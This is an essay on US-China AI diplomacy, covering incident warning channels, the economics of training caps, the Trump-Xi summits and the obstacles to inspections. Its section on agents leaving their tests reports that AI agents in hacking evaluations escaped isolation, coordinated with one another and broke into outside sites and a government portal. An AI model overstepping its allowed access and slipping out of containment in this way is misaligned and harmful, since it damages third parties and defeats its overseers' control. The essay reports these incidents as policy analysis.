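China may not see itself as racing for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. If he is right, China would give up less by accepting a limit than Americans usually suppose. However, the paper warns that China may come to feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. American officials could therefore help start a race by describing one to win support for spending.

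### A warning instead of a cap

The two countries could begin with a weaker bargain, which might be called mutual warning. Each could still train models of any size but would tell the other about accidents and systems that had become dangerous. This requires only disclosure, whereas a cap on training requires a country to give up something it wants and inspectors to look for hidden training runs. But violations of mutual warning are harder to prove, because an outsider can rarely show that a government knew of a danger and kept quiet.

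*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that rivals exchange the locations of their main data centres and reports on what their unreleased systems can do. The exchange would prepare for inspections and help each government judge when the other was close to something catastrophic. Governments might agree on a cap later, when the danger was clearer to both.

It is in both countries' interest to warn each other about accidents. A government may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent and it began breaking into Chinese hospitals. The United States would have good reason to tell China quickly, even in the middle of an AI race, because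 China might otherwise think it was under attack and retaliate.

Warnings about capabilities are different, because they can erode the leader's advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the claim that a country which alone had powerful AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance in every area of power. A leader that expected this would not want to announce how close it was. In an invented example where success is worth 50 and failure 10, a leader with an 80% chance of success if it stays silent has an expected value of 42. A warning would give its rival several months to steal the system, sabotage it or speed up its own work. If that cut the leader's chance of success to 40%, the expected value would fall to 26.

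Trump made a similar argument in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. That position rules out an exchange about capabilities as long as he believes the lead is large and valuable, but it would still allow a hotline for accidents.

Silence is also risky for the leader, because a rival that suspects a decisive advantage may attack before it is too late. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay by the political scientist Michael Mazarr, suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A leader with no plan to disarm its rival would benefit from proving that it has none. But its assurances would be hard to believe, because a leader with such a plan would offer the same ones.

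### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, dangers that governments had mostly discussed in the abstract led to real incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

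No government had ordered these attacks and the developers had not intended them, so they were good evidence that the two countries had a common interest. A Chinese company's agents could escape control in the same way. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the incidents made a discussion about loss of control urgent and perhaps possible, though it did not expect a treaty.

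In Gan's model, a greater fear of racing can strengthen an agreement. Suppose the incidents persuaded both governments that a race carried a 50% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%. Racing would be worth 0.7, cooperation would bring a gain of 1.8, and the shortest workable response window would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.9. The agreement would then last more than two years. At a risk of 54%, however, restarting after a violation would be worth 0.58, less than the 0.6 from waiting, so the injured country would no longer restart and its threat to do so would not deter violations.

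In an interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI attacks and called continued work at the frontier by American laboratories "the best defense" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Stronger models may help defenders, but his argument does not apply to the July attack, in which the agents belonged to a leading American developer.

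### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments had been talking about AI before the incidents. They held their first official talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart official talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials met in September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

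After a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned a dialogue on risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both measures are closer to mutual warning than to a cap.

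By early December neither government had publicly shown that the incident channel was working. For the channel to work, officials have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and whether a company may report directly. If OpenAI had to get approval from several American agencies before anyone could warn China about an escaped agent, the warning might arrive after the damage was done.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its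 official account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

On 20 November Trump also announced "joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the countries would negotiate them. The announcement is consistent with his speech in Shenzhen, because he could reject an international agency and still accept rules agreed directly with Xi. But it suggests that he would resist a regime with many members, such as the certification system of Trager and colleagues. He has said that he wants "moderate regulations", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of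 value.

The promise about military decisions would require little of either government and would be hard to check. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would first have to define a major military action and say how much a human must do. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. American commanders have the same incentive, which discourages careful human review.

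The promise also places no limit on training. "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins," Trump said at the same press conference. If he believes that, he places a very high value on the American payoff from a successful breakout, and Gan's condition for cooperation would fail. Speeches are weak evidence of what a government would accept in negotiation, but American policy also suggests that Washington places a high value on winning. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

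China responded by threatening countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the newspaper that China's priority was to stop further export controls. China could therefore offer verified limits on training in return for chips. But neither government has publicly proposed such an exchange, and Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, shortly before their trade truce expires in January.

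### Could Beijing accept an independent regulator?

A compute agreement would need someone other than the developers to check the data centres. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that they passed safety tests, which deal largely with forbidden content. The government could easily add a compute threshold to these rules, but it would still have to find out whether companies obeyed it. Illegal CFC factories in Shandong and Hebei ran for years despite a national ban.

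A regulator independent of the government is much less likely. The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party, so it can overrule a company but could not expose a project that the party leadership wanted to hide. Foreign governments would treat its certificates as China's own statements. Chinese law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

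Many Chinese experts also doubt American motives. In June 2026 Anthropic called for AI developers to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for inspections was meant to protect American companies or collect intelligence. Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua collection, expects transparency about nuclear and other strategic capabilities to remain difficult in the near future. He recommends that the two countries build on the principles they have already agreed on and cooperate first on less sensitive matters such as risk assessment.

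China has nevertheless accepted foreign inspectors when it had enough to gain. It admits chemical weapons inspectors to its factories, and it lets the IAEA inspect some civilian nuclear plants, though as a nuclear-weapon state it chooses which plants to offer. In a closer parallel, China for more than a decade stopped American regulators from inspecting the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law that would remove such companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued for three years. In August 2022 China agreed to inspections. American officials examined the work of two audit firms in Hong Kong that autumn and reported in December that they had full access.

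The threat worked because China could end it by admitting the inspectors, a kind of choice that American chip controls do not offer. But in the same month that China agreed, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York exchange. They cited costs and low trading, though many analysts suspected that Beijing also wanted to keep Americans from seeing their records. Although a stock exchange can function without such companies, a compute agreement could not allow the most sensitive data centres to leave.

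Mixed teams of American and Chinese inspectors might be easier for China to accept than an independent regulator. They could visit a fixed list of civilian data centres, using equipment that both governments had examined, and report only whether a site had kept to the limit. Intelligence agencies would have to monitor military sites, as they did under most Cold War agreements, and either country could still break the agreement with a hidden cluster. The United States would also have to admit Chinese inspectors to data centres run by Google or Microsoft. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".
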